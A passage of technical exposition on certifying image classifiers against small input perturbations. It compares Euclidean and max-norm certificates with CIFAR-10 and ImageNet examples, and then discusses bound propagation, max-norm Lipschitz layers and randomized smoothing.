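Many tests instead let every input value change by up to ε, which corresponds to the max norm. A Euclidean certificate also covers this case, but its guarantee is weak. With n input values, the whole change can have Euclidean length √n · ε, so the certified ε is only the Euclidean radius divided by √n.

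A CIFAR-10 image has n = 3,072 input values, so √n is about 55. A Euclidean radius of 108/255 therefore guarantees protection against changes of just under 2 of the 255 levels in every value. Protection against changes of 8 levels would take a radius of 1.74, about four times as large. For an ImageNet classifier with 150,528 input values, even a radius of 1 guarantees protection only against changes of less than one level in every value.

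Multiplying max norms directly avoids this conversion, but the product is usually looser in that norm, even when training penalizes it.

Bound propagation fits this problem much better because the allowed inputs form a box and the method already works with a range for each value. This avoids the enlargement that weakens it for Euclidean perturbations. One can also train with it by computing the worst possible scores within the box and minimizing the loss at those scores. Chiu and colleagues describe bound propagation as particularly effective here and note that many highly ranked entries in VNN-COMP, a competition for neural network verifiers, rely on it.

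Lipschitz networks can also target the max norm directly. Fazlyab and colleagues point to neurons that compute the max-norm distance between their input and a learned vector. By the triangle inequality, this output changes by at most the distance the input moves, so a stack of such layers has a product bound of 1 in the max norm.

Randomized smoothing also competes with bound propagation. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* reports that converting smoothing's Euclidean certificates can give state-of-the-art results for per-pixel changes, even though the conversion divides the certified radius by √n. The case for bound propagation is therefore strongest where a certificate must be deterministic.
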